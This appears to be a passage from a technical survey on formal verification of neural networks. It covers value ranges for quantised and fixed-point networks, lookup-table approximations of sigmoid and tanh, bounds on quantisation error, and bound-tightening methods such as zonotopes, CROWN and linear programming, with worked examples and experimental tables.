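Ranges are also useful before verification, for choosing a network's number format. The fixed-point networks of Sena and colleagues have no clipping step to keep sums within the format, so a sum that is too large wraps around. For example, if a variable ranges from −15.5 to 15.5, the format ⟨2, 2⟩ is too small because it cannot represent anything above 1.75, but ⟨5, 2⟩ can hold the whole range.

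Sena and colleagues scaled all inputs to [0, 1] and then bounded each neuron's value using the absolute values of its weights. They note that Frama-C's ranges would serve the same purpose. The largest magnitude was 23.3 in the Iris network and 53.9 in the Vocalic network. The integer parts, 23 and 53, take five and six bits, so with a sign bit the Iris network needs at least 6 integer bits and the Vocalic network at least 7.

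A loose range also reduces the precision of the deployed network. In an 8-bit word, 7 integer bits leave one bit for the fraction, so neighbouring values are 1/2 apart. For the pre-activation 2x1 − 3x2 on the unit square, adding the absolute weights gives a bound of 5, which requires 4 integer bits. The interval [−3, 2] requires only 3, so the spare bit could be used for the fraction. However, the range must cover every input the network will receive in use, not just the region in one property.

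### Integer programming instead of bit-vectors

Later tools often describe the network as an integer program, a list of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) report in *QEBVerif* that two such methods had already outperformed the bit-vector approach of Henzinger and colleagues.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied integer programming to PyTorch's quantisation scheme in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. PyTorch stores a real number v as the integer round(v/s + z), where the scale s can be any positive real number and the zero point z is the integer that represents 0. Because the scales need not be powers of two, a layer multiplies its sums by a constant instead of using a bit shift, then rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result, for example to [0, 255].

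Rounding would be awkward to encode as a staircase with a case for each step. Two inequalities are enough, however. If p is the value before rounding and q the integer after it, then

q − p ≤ 0.5 and p − q ≤ 0.5 − ε,

where ε is a constant small enough to leave exactly one possible q for each p that can occur. Each clip consists of a maximum and a minimum, and each of these needs two variables that are 0 or 1.

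Huang and colleagues compute linear bounds with Marabou before calling the integer programming solver. They added a rule for rounding, which widens the bounds by up to 0.5 on each side, and they express the clip as two ReLUs, which Marabou already supports. If the bounds do not prove the property on their own, the bounds can still simplify the integer program by fixing the phases of some neurons.

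Huang and colleagues tested 100 MNIST images per setting, with a limit of 300 seconds each. Every pixel could change by up to r. The table shows how many of the 100 problems timed out without and with the bounds:

| Network | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 12 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 neurons | 0 → 0 | 7 → 7 | 31 → 36 | 57 → 60 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 7 → 3 | 77 → 38 | 98 → 81 | 98 → 94 |
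| Two hidden layers of 512 | 97 → 16 | 100 → 89 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 94 → 0 | 84 → 5 | 70 → 11 | 46 → 11 |

The bounds helped most in small regions. For the convolutional network at r = 4, they reduced the total time from 28,235 seconds to 222, with each timeout counted as 300 seconds. In large regions they decide few neurons. On the smallest network they slightly worsened performance from r = 8 onwards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overhead.

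Most problems on that small network are falsifiable at r = 16, which fits the earlier finding that ranges help little with falsifiable properties. On the convolutional network, however, the bounds cut the timeouts from 46 to 11 at r = 16, even though the full tool found counterexamples for 87% of the images. So ranges can also speed up the search for counterexamples, at least with this kind of solver, but a direct search usually helps more. On the smallest network at r = 16, adding a search that follows the network's gradients reduced the timeouts from 60 to 15.

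### Bounding the error that quantisation introduces

QEBVerif, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, uses ranges to bound how far the output of an integer network can be from that of the original network. Computing a range for each network separately and subtracting them would ignore the fact that both networks receive the same input, which is the same mistake as computing x − x as [−1, 1] instead of 0.

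QEBVerif therefore also computes a range for the *difference* at every neuron. Let w and x be a weight and an input in the original network, and w′ and x′ their quantised counterparts. Then

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

Both terms on the right are small if quantisation changes the weights and inputs only a little. Each hidden neuron also has an allowance of half a step for rounding.

In an example from the paper, a neuron computes 1.2x1 − 0.2x2, and quantisation changes the weights to 1.25 and −0.25. The original neuron has the range [0.36, 0.92], and the integer neuron has the range [1, 4] in units of 0.25, or [0.25, 1]. Subtracting these ranges gives an error range of [−0.67, 0.64], while the formula above gives [−0.19, 0.13], which is about a quarter as wide.

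If the difference ranges do not prove the required limit, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program. It uses the neuron ranges to simplify the program and can add the difference ranges as extra constraints. On networks for ACAS Xu and MNIST, with a limit of one hour per task, the ranges alone proved 60% of the tasks. Adding the solver raised the share of completed tasks to 86%, and adding the extra constraints raised it to 89%. The constraints did not help on every task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they sometimes interfere with the solver's heuristics.

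Their experiments also show when plain intervals are the better choice. For an ACAS Xu network and the smallest input regions, they compared plain intervals with a version that tracks linear bounds:

| Bits | Average width of the error range, plain intervals | Average width, linear bounds | Tasks proved out of 25, plain intervals | Tasks proved out of 25, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 145.7 | 15 | 0 |
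| 8 | 3.57 | 0.01 | 0 | 24 |

With 4 bits, the allowance for rounding is large, and linear bounds accumulate and magnify it from layer to layer. Plain interval analysis rounds the endpoints exactly, and clipping stops the intervals from growing. With 8 bits, the allowance is small, and the linear bounds' ability to track how neurons depend on the inputs matters more. On the shallower MNIST networks, linear bounds proved more tasks than plain intervals even with 4 bits.

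Newer work on quantisation error includes *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), which analyses this error with zonotopes, shapes that can record linear relations between variables, unlike boxes. Other researchers study hardware faults and sabotage. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers an attacker who flips individual bits of a network, so the weights are no longer constants.

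## Value ranges and activation functions replaced by lookup tables

The integer networks in the last section have activation functions made of straight pieces, which can be encoded for a solver with one or two comparisons. Sigmoid and tanh contain an exponential, which neither linear arithmetic nor bit-vector logic includes. QNNVerifier therefore replaces each function with a lookup table of precomputed outputs. Value ranges help because a neuron whose pre-activation stays within a short interval can only reach a few rows of its table.

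### Why solvers struggle with sigmoid and tanh

Song and colleagues identify ReLU as the only non-linear activation function with an efficient encoding, because it needs only one if-then-else. To encode a sigmoid exactly as C code computes it, a tool needs the source code of the exponential function. The formula then contains every multiplication and rounding step in that code, repeated for each neuron.

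It is also unclear which source code to use. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the exact result of an addition or a square root. Menezes and colleagues note that it only recommends correct rounding for functions such as the exponential, so the same program can give different outputs on two platforms. Manino and colleagues considered two open-source libraries, MUSL, which does not always round correctly, and CORE-MATH, which does. CORE-MATH's algorithms have formal proofs, but its sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers do not support.

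A lookup table avoids computing the exponential in the activation function. It stores the function's value at evenly spaced inputs, and the program rounds each pre-activation to one of these inputs and looks up the stored value. The solver treats the table as an array of constants and the rounded pre-activation as an index into it.

If the deployed device uses the same table, the formula describes the device exactly. Otherwise the table is an approximation, and a proof about the network with tables holds for the deployed network only if the proof accounts for the table's error.

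### How many rows a table needs

Sena and colleagues derive the number of rows from the steepest slope of the function. On an interval of length L, the Lipschitz constant of a function σ is the smallest λ that satisfies |σ(u) − σ(v)| ≤ λ|u − v| for all u and v in the interval. The slope of the sigmoid is sigmoid(u)·(1 − sigmoid(u)), a product of two numbers that add up to 1, so it is at most 1/4. For tanh, λ is 1.

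A table with N evenly spaced samples, including both ends of the interval, has an error of at most ε if

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The samples divide the interval into N − 1 gaps, each of width L/(N − 1).
2. Rounding moves a pre-activation to one end of its gap, so it moves by at most L/(N − 1), and the function's value changes by at most λL/(N − 1).
3. This is at most ε exactly when N − 1 ≥ Lλ/ε.

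For the sigmoid on the interval from −20 to 20 with ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 samples, spaced 0.04 apart. Tanh would need 4,001. If the program always rounds to the nearest sample, it shifts each pre-activation by at most half a gap, so 501 samples are enough for the sigmoid.

The formula does not apply to the tails beyond ±20, where L is infinite. Sena and colleagues use one sample for each tail because the slope there is negligible. It is safer to justify this by bounding the sigmoid directly. For u ≤ −20, the sigmoid lies between 0 and sigmoid(−20), about 2 × 10^(−9), so any constant in that range is accurate enough. The same argument works for the right tail, where the values are just below 1.

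By the same argument, the tails can start at ±4.6 instead of ±20 when ε = 0.01, because the sigmoid is already within 0.01 of 0 or 1 there. The middle then needs only 231 samples.

For fixed-point networks, the table should also suit the number format. Sena and colleagues advise choosing ε much smaller than the step between neighbouring fixed-point numbers. With 4 fractional bits, there are only 193 possible pre-activations between −6 and 6, so a table can have a row for each. With 16 fractional bits, the step is about 0.000015, and the bound requires 196,609 rows on the same interval even to bring ε down to one step.

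### Which rows a neuron can reach

In their experiments, Sena and colleagues used tables on [−6, 6]. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, such a table has 1,201 rows.

Suppose interval analysis bounds a neuron's pre-activation to [−0.35, 0.42]. Rounding preserves order, so the neuron can only use the 78 table rows from −0.35 to 0.42, and no allowed input reaches the other 1,123. Because the sigmoid never decreases, the first and last of these 78 rows give the output range, [0.413, 0.604].

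A lookup table gives the solver one case per reachable row, compared with two cases for a ReLU. For the seven neurons in the hidden layer of the Iris network, cutting every table from 1,201 rows to 78 reduces the number of combinations from about 4 × 10^21 to about 2 × 10^13. As with ReLUs, these are worst-case counts, because a solver can often rule out many rows at once.

The number of reachable rows depends on the input region. If sigmoids replace the two ReLUs in the running example, the pre-activation ranges on the unit square are still [−3, 2] and [0, 5], and each neuron reaches 501 rows. When both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6], the ranges shrink to [−1, 0] and [2, 3], and each neuron reaches 101 rows.

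Beyond ±6, the tables return a constant, which is 0 or 1 for the sigmoid and −1 or 1 for tanh. A sigmoid neuron with the range [6.3, 9.1] therefore always outputs 1, so a tool can delete the neuron's weighted sum and add its outgoing weights to the biases of the next layer. If the range is [5.2, 9.1], the tool keeps 81 rows of the table and the constant.

For a function that rises and falls, such as GELU, the tool has to take the smallest and largest values in the reachable rows. This is simpler than finding the turning points of the original function. It is also a sensible precaution for sigmoid and tanh tables, because imprecise rounding in a library could put neighbouring rows in the wrong order. Checking once that the rows are sorted rules out this error.

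### Fitting the table to the range

When the table is only the verifier's approximation of a smooth function, the verifier can place the rows anywhere. A pre-activation range then reduces L in the sampling bound. For [−0.35, 0.42] and ε = 0.01, the bound falls to 21 rows. Alternatively, spreading all 1,201 rows over this range reduces the error bound from 0.0025 to 0.00016.

A known input range can also reduce λ, the limit on the activation function's slope. On [3, 5] the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.046, so 11 table rows are enough for an error of 0.01, compared with 51 using the slope limit of 0.25 that holds for all inputs.

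Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, describe a verifier for Ising machines, which search for the best setting of two-valued variables but have few variables available. The verifier uses interval propagation to find each neuron's reachable range, then divides that range evenly into cells. For each cell, it records the smallest and largest values of the activation function, which gives one staircase below the curve and another above it. Bounds computed from the two staircases hold for the original function, so a coarse division makes the bounds less precise but keeps them sound.

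Encodings of this kind usually have one two-valued variable per cell. Li and colleagues instead number the cells in binary, so k cells need only log2(k) two-valued variables, rounded up. Using value ranges to reduce the cells from 1,201 to 78 therefore removes only four of these variables per neuron (from 11 to 7), compared with 1,123 in the usual encoding. Unreachable cells are still worth removing, because the binary encoding also has a continuous variable for every cell.

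Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, go further and let neurons have different numbers of pieces. They replace each activation function with straight pieces instead of steps, and work in three stages:

1. Interval analysis gives each neuron a range.
2. A dynamic program finds the best breakpoints in that range for one piece, two pieces and so on, and records the remaining error e.
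3. A second optimisation distributes a fixed total number of pieces over the network, so as to minimise the sum of S·e over all neurons. Here S bounds how strongly an error at the neuron affects the output.

In tests on networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, this gave consistently narrower output ranges than using the same number of pieces for every neuron. The total running time was roughly the same, although preparation could take up a significant part of it on small networks.

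A lookup table with n gaps has an error of at most λL/n, so for a fixed total number of gaps, the weighted error bound is smallest when each neuron's n is proportional to the square root of SλL. If two neurons have the same S and λ but one has a range four times as wide, it should get twice as many gaps.

Published tools use only some of these connections between ranges and tables:

- Sena and colleagues and Song and colleagues describe no step that deletes unreachable rows, so the solver has to work out from the `assume` statements which rows remain.
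- ESBMC v7.4's special treatment of single-value ranges would suit saturated neurons, but Menezes and colleagues do not test it on tables.
- Li and colleagues divide each neuron's reachable range into steps, and Schwartz and colleagues do the same with straight pieces.
- Distributing the rows of lookup tables by the square-root rule follows from the error bounds, but none of these tools does it.

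### How table error adds up across layers

A range computed for the smooth function may be slightly too narrow for the table. To find out by how much, compare the original network with the version that uses tables, on the same input. If the two pre-activations of a neuron differ by at most d, then its outputs differ by at most

λd + e,

where e is the largest error of the table. The term λd is the most that the smooth function can change over a distance d, and e covers the switch from the function to the table. Schwartz and colleagues prove this for straight pieces, but the argument uses only the slope of the original function and so holds for tables too, despite their jumps.

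If δ lists the error bounds for a layer's inputs, the error bounds for its outputs are λ|W|δ + e, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

The running example needs a second layer to show the effect. Let p = sigmoid(2x1 − 3x2) and q = sigmoid(x1 + 4x2) be the first-layer neurons, and let r = sigmoid(4p − 3q) be a neuron in the second layer. Both x1 and x2 lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The tables round their inputs to the nearest two decimal places, so e = 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.00125.

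| Value | Range for smooth functions | Largest difference | Range that also covers the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | [0.2689, 0.5000] | 0.00125 | [0.2676, 0.5013] |
| q | [0.8807, 0.9526] | 0.00125 | [0.8795, 0.9539] |
| 4p − 3q | [−1.7820, −0.6423] | (4 + 3) × 0.00125 = 0.00875 | [−1.7908, −0.6336] |
| r | [0.1440, 0.3448] | 0.25 × 0.00875 + 0.00125 ≈ 0.0034 | [0.1406, 0.3482] |

In a deeper network, the error bound depends on the weights. Let S be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron. Each further layer of a sigmoid network multiplies the bound by S/4 and then adds the table error e. If S is below 4, the bound levels off. If S is 20 and e is 0.0025, the bound grows to 0.015 after the second layer, 0.078 after the third and 0.39 after the fourth. For tanh networks, the threshold for S is 1 instead of 4.

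The Vocalic network has large weights by this standard. The bound that Sena and colleagues used to choose its number format suggests that the absolute values of one neuron's weights add up to about 54. If this neuron is not in the first layer, an error of 0.0025 in each of its inputs could shift its pre-activation by 0.13.

Schwartz and colleagues warn that such bounds are loose because they use the steepest slope anywhere in a neuron's range and ignore errors that cancel. A narrow range can lower the steepest slope. If a pre-activation lies in [3, 5] in both networks, λ is below 0.046 instead of 0.25, so the neuron passes on less than a fifth as much of the earlier error.

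The simplest way to avoid widening is to run the interval analysis on the network that already contains the tables. The analysis then takes the output ranges from the reachable table rows and needs no separate error term.

If the same ranges have to cover both networks, plain interval propagation only needs to round each pre-activation range outwards to the table's inputs before applying the function. For example, [−0.353, 0.417] becomes [−0.36, 0.42]. Every value in the old range and its nearest table input both lie in the new one, so the smooth function and the table both give outputs between sigmoid(−0.36) and sigmoid(0.42). If a range extends beyond ±6, the output range must also include the constant for that tail. Each endpoint moves by less than 0.01, which changes the output bound by less than 0.0025. This shortcut may fail for more precise methods, which use relations between neurons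 that the tables can slightly break, so ranges from those methods need the full error bound.

### One, two or three decimal places

Sena and colleagues tested how the resolution of the tables affects the verdicts. They used the same 156 problems as in their experiment on ranges: 81 for the Iris network (tanh) and 75 for the Vocalic network (sigmoid). The tables covered [−6, 6] with one, two or three decimal places, and the code included Frama-C's ranges in every test.

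| Decimal places | Rows | Iris: safe | Iris: falsifiable | Iris: timeout | Vocalic: safe | Vocalic: falsifiable | Vocalic: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 72 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 54 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,201 | 72 | 9 | 0 | 22 | 53 | 0 |
| 3 | 12,001 | 70 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

Increasing the lookup table's precision from one decimal to two changed only one verdict. ESBMC found a counterexample to one Vocalic property with the one-decimal table but declared the property safe with the two-decimal table. With one decimal, each sigmoid can be off by up to 0.0125, which was apparently enough to change the classification in a close case.

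At three decimals, all 62 falsifiable problems and four safe ones timed out. Sena and colleagues attribute the timeouts to running out of memory, and say the problem was more noticeable on the Vocalic network because it is larger.

But network size cannot be the main cause. On the small Iris network, all nine falsifiable problems also failed, while only two of the 72 safe ones did. The size of the input region explains part of this difference. The falsifiable Iris problems all use one of the two largest of the nine box sizes, so their neurons probably reach the most table rows. However, for the letter "I" in the Vocalic set, even the smallest box contained a counterexample at 16 and 32 bits, and those problems failed too.

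A more likely explanation is that proofs and counterexamples require different information from the tables. To prove a property, the solver may need only bounds on a neuron's output, such as 0.41 to 0.61, which the ranges already provide. To build a counterexample, it has to choose one table row for every neuron, and all these rows must be consistent with each other. The experiment does not test this explanation.

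Even when ESBMC finished, it usually took longer with finer tables. Sena and colleagues attribute the exceptions to changes in the neurons' outputs, which can make a violation appear earlier or later in the search, or not at all.

They used two decimal places in their other experiments, since three caused too many timeouts. To check the result, they ran the counterexamples through a MATLAB version of the networks with the original activation functions, and all were valid. This is good evidence that the falsifiable verdicts are correct. The safe verdicts had no comparable check, since running a network on individual inputs cannot prove that no counterexample exists.

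Of the 94 safe verdicts, 90 were the same at three decimals. This is weaker support for the Vocalic network than it seems, because the third decimal does not reduce the sigmoid table's largest error. Just beyond ±6, the table returns 0 or 1 and is off by about 0.0025 at every resolution. Between −6 and 6, the two-decimal table is already accurate to 0.00125 with rounding to the nearest row. For tanh, however, the third decimal cuts the largest error from 0.005 to 0.0005.

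The paper is inconsistent about which resolution it used. Its limitations section says that the experiments used three decimals and that MATLAB confirmed all adversarial cases. This must be a slip, because ESBMC found no counterexamples to confirm at three decimals. Sena's (2021) master's dissertation, *Automated Verification and Refutation of Quantized Neural Networks*, repeats both statements and adds that three decimals would suit a system that needs more accuracy, because two already give reliable counterexamples.

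### Refining boxes instead of choosing a resolution

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella used a staircase of boxes, which avoids fixing the resolution in advance. All boxes have the same width p. Schwartz and colleagues explain that the method bounds the sigmoid on each box using the fact that the sigmoid never decreases. If a pre-activation lies between 0 and 0.5, for example, the box allows any output between sigmoid(0) = 0.5 and sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 0.62. A lookup table would give a single value, which might be wrong. The box contains the true value, so a proof for the boxes also holds for the original network.

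The price is that the solver can choose outputs that the sigmoid never produces. The method deals with this in a loop:

1. Start with a large p and ask the solver for a violation. If there is none, the network is safe.
2. If the solver finds one, run the original network on the same input. If the output really breaks the property, the network is unsafe.
3. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Reduce p and start again.

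The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) explains why the paper calls this refinement counterexample-*triggered* and not counterexample-guided. A spurious counterexample shows that p is too large, but does not affect where the boxes become narrower. Every neuron gets finer boxes over its whole table, including the parts outside its value range. This is wasteful because, as the blog post notes, a very small p means a long wait.

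Pulina and Tacchella also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained the network, which brought its outputs closer to the safe interval. According to the blog post, this was practical because the network was tiny and had only 141 training examples, so training took less than a second.

Later work made the refinement more selective. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2022) start with a rough approximation of the sigmoid and refine it lazily, guided by counterexamples. They needed this to verify properties defined by a generative model that learns realistic changes to an image. The generative model itself contains sigmoids, which existing verifiers could not approximate tightly enough.

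### Straight pieces or steps

Approximating a smooth curve takes far fewer line segments than constant steps. Halving the spacing between a table's points halves its error, but cuts the error of straight lines between the same points to about a quarter. On [−4.6, 4.6], 11 line segments of equal width keep the sigmoid's error below 0.01, while the sampling bound requires a table with 231 rows. According to Schwartz and colleagues, functions with up to five line segments approximate sigmoid and tanh well.

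They also prove that any continuous function made of straight pieces is a weighted sum of ReLUs. A verifier for ReLU networks can therefore handle the approximation if it can add a bounded error variable to each neuron.

The error variable has to cover the whole curve, not just the sample points. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction for the gaps between samples but leave it out of their implementation, which stores each activation function as 1,000 sample points. The correction was negligible in the cases they examined by hand, but without it the computed ranges are not strictly guaranteed for the original functions.

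Steps still have an advantage in bit-vector formulas. The output is constant within each cell, so the solver doesn't have to multiply the pre-activation by a slope, and multiplication is among the operations that need the most logic gates to encode.

### Tables in deployed hardware

Some hardware already computes its activation functions with lookup tables. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Learnable Non-Linear Activation Functions via Lookup-Based FPGA Acceleration* (2025) describes such a design for FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits. The networks learn a separate activation function for each connection between neurons. For each connection, a block rounds the input to a chosen number of bits, and a table holds the function's outputs. An accumulator then adds up the results for each neuron.

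For this kind of device, the table is the function to verify, so the bounds need no allowance for approximation error. An 8-bit input can reach at most 256 rows, and a range for the input selects a contiguous block of them. The learned functions can rise and fall, so an analysis has to search the whole block for the smallest and largest output. This search is fast and gives an exact result for each table.

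The encoding of Li and colleagues also represents step functions exactly, so it could do the same for these tables. Plain intervals can still become very wide across several layers. Schwartz and colleagues report that such intervals tend to give very coarse bounds on networks with learned activation functions.

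## Tighter ranges, and ranges recomputed during the search

Plain intervals become loose because they do not record which neurons depend on the same inputs. A verifier can get tighter ranges by using an analysis that keeps some of these dependencies, or by splitting the problem into cases and computing new ranges for each one. The strongest verifiers for real-valued networks use both methods. QNNVerifier takes plain intervals from Frama-C and inserts them once, without recomputing them for separate cases.

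### Keeping linear relations between neurons

The improvement that takes the least computation is the symbolic interval, which bounds a neuron from below and above by linear expressions in the network's inputs. If no ReLU is undecided, the two expressions are the same and describe the neuron exactly. In the running example, both ReLUs are active near (0.8, 0.2), so the symbolic interval gives the exact range of f = 3x1 + x2 instead of one 2.5 times as wide.

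The simplest version drops the expression at an undecided ReLU and keeps only a numerical range for the output. On the unit square, the first neuron's output is then kept only as the range [0, 2], while the second neuron's is still x1 + 4x2. The upper bound for f is the maximum of 2 + x1 + 4x2, which is 7 again.

More precise methods keep a linear relation at undecided ReLUs too. If a pre-activation z has the range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then

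αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for every slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin. In the example, a = 2x1 − 3x2 has the range [−3, 2], so ReLU(a) ≤ 0.4a + 1.2. Substituting the definitions of a and b gives

f ≤ 0.4(2x1 − 3x2) + 1.2 + x1 + 4x2 = 1.8x1 + 2.8x2 + 1.2.

The right-hand side is at most 5.8 on the unit square, so the upper bound falls from 7 to 5.8, which proves f ≤ 6 without a solver. The bound is tighter because the negative weight of x2 in the first neuron now cancels part of its positive weight in the second.

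Zonotopes use the same relaxation but represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each in [−1, 1]. With x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2, the pre-activations are a = −0.5 + e1 − 1.5e2 and b = 2.5 + 0.5e1 + 2e2. An undecided ReLU adds a noise term for the error of its relaxation, and the lower line usually has the same slope as the upper one. Here ReLU(a) lies between 0.4a and 0.4a + 1.2, so it becomes 0.4a + 0.6 + 0.6e3. Then f = 2.9 + 0.9e1 + 1.4e2 + 0.6e3, whose upper bound is again 5.8.

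DeepPoly and CROWN, which are essentially the same analysis, leave the slope of each ReLU's lower line free. The analysis starts from the neuron being bound and works backwards, replacing each earlier ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. For example, the upper bound on an output rb − ra uses the lower line of ra, because ra has a negative coefficient. Setting that line's slope α to 0 gives a bound of 5, which is exact, whereas the zonotope's slope of 0.4 gives 5.4.

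As Le and colleagues explain, DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. It makes this choice for each neuron separately, so the result may not give the tightest output bound. In the example it picks 0. If the network also had a connection that bypassed the ReLU and computed a − ra, the true maximum would be 0, but α = 0 would give an upper bound of 2, and only α = 1 would give 0. The optimised form, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the output bound. This requires repeating the analysis at every step.

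Linear programming can give tighter ranges by imposing ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z and the upper line together for every undecided ReLU in the earlier layers. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values of one pre-activation under these constraints, so each neuron requires two linear programs.

| Method | Range of f = ra + rb | Range of rb − ra |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0, 7] | [−2, 5] |
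| Symbolic intervals, simplest version | [0, 7] | [−2, 5] |
| Zonotope | [0, 5.8] | [−1.2, 5.4] |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | [0, 5.8] | [−1.2, 5] |
| Linear programming | [0, 5.8] | [−1.2, 5] |
| True range | [0, 5] | [−1, 5] |

The zonotope's upper bound for rb − ra is worse than the plain interval's, so it is worth computing both and keeping the better endpoint. Linear programming gives no improvement here because only one ReLU is undecided.

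### Measured widths on ACAS Xu

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, compared several of these methods on the ACAS Xu networks, using the input region of property 1. They also added a more expensive method based on the fact that y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(z − y) ≥ 0.

The first two conditions make the product at most 0, so it must equal 0, and y must be either 0 or z. A semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns include matrices without negative eigenvalues, can use such quadratic conditions to compute sound bounds. It can also include conditions that link groups of ReLUs.

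| Method | Average width of the first output's range | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| Optimised linear bounds (α-CROWN) | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| Star sets (NNV) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| Semidefinite, ReLUs separate | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, ReLUs in groups | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same with tighter neuron ranges | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the time for the neuron ranges |

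Star sets describe the reachable values with linear constraints. On these networks, α-CROWN was looser than both star sets and the semidefinite programs, although Le and colleagues call it the tightest incomplete method (one that may end without an answer). The best semidefinite bounds are a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's, but a network with five outputs needs ten such bounds, and computing all ten takes about 43 minutes of solver time.

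This computation is easier to justify if a tool does it only once. Khalife and colleagues suggest computing the neuron ranges before the search, because ranges for the whole input region remain valid in every part of that region. When they passed their neuron ranges to α-CROWN, its output ranges became about 33% narrower.

The same experiment shows how loose plain intervals are in the deeper layers of ACAS Xu. The semidefinite method narrowed the neuron ranges by 39% on average in the fifth hidden layer and by 62% in the sixth. With additional constraints on pairs of neurons, the reduction in the deepest layer reached 96–98%.

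### Time spent on bounds and time saved in solving

Tighter bounds are worthwhile only if they save more solving time than they cost. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared three kinds of bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits:

- "Strong" bounds come from solving an exact mixed-integer program for each neuron.
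- "Weak" bounds come from the corresponding linear program.
- "Naive" bounds use a single number per layer, which is cruder than interval analysis. In the running example they give [−5, 5] for both a and b, so even the second ReLU stays undecided.

The weak bounds were usually close to the strong ones and took much less time to compute. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers, a weak bound was twice as large as the strong one. Badilla and colleagues then gave each kind of bound to a solver that searched for misclassified images for up to one hour.

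The solver finished the most problems with strong bounds. But weak bounds did better overall when the researchers counted every problem where the solver came within 1% of the optimum, even though the time spent computing bounds didn't count toward the hour. Naive bounds worked about as well as the others on shallow networks, while strong bounds helped most on the deepest ones. The researchers tested each combination of architecture and bounds on only ten problems, so small differences mean little. Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, linear programming in the middle and exact bounds in the deepest layers.

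Tjeng and colleagues make the choice for each neuron instead. Their *progressive tightening* rests on the fact that a tighter range stops being useful once it decides a ReLU. For each pre-activation, the tool does the following:

1. Compute an upper bound with plain intervals. If it is at most 0, the ReLU is always inactive, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound with plain intervals. If it is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, so stop.
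3. If the ReLU is still undecided, repeat both steps with linear programming and keep the best bounds found.

If the ReLU remains undecided, its bounds enter the mixed-integer program as coefficients. For the first neuron of the running example, with a variable s that is 0 or 1, the constraints are

ra ≥ 0, ra ≥ a, ra ≤ 2s and ra ≤ a + 3(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces ra = 0, and s = 1 forces ra = a. The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating s from the last two constraints gives ra ≤ 0.4a + 1.2, the upper line from before. Narrower ranges lower this line, so they help even at undecided ReLUs.

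To measure each part of their method, Tjeng and colleagues removed one at a time. The test network was a convolutional classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be robust, and every pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.1. Times are averages per image:

| Setting | Time for bounds | Time for solving | Total | Mean search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 |
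| No progressive tightening (linear programming at once) | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 |
| Bounds ignore the restricted input region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 649.63 |
| Same coefficient on both sides | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

Progressive tightening roughly halved the total time but did not change the number of search nodes, so it only produced the same useful information faster. The input region mattered far more. In the third row, the tool computed bounds for all valid images instead of just those near the image in question. It could reuse most of this work, so the table leaves out 3,593 seconds of one-off computation, which would add only about 0.4 seconds per image across the 10,000 test images. The main drawback was a larger search, which grew from 2 nodes to 650.

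The last row replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. In the running example, the upper line becomes 0.5a + 1.5, which raises the bound on f from 5.8 to 6.

The number of undecided ReLUs predicts solving time better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues used a different method to train a second network with the same architecture. It had 546 undecided ReLUs per image on average, compared with 121 for the test network, and took 136 seconds instead of 3.5. Part of the difference comes from the output layer, where bounds ruled out fewer wrong classes in the second network.

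*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) applies the same principle to linear bounds. Luna first computes plain intervals, then runs CROWN only for neurons that these leave undecided. It also skips CROWN in the first layer, where plain intervals are exact. In α-CROWN, gradient descent optimizes only the output bound, so it can loosen the ranges of hidden neurons along the way. Luna's version therefore keeps the tightest range found so far for each hidden neuron.

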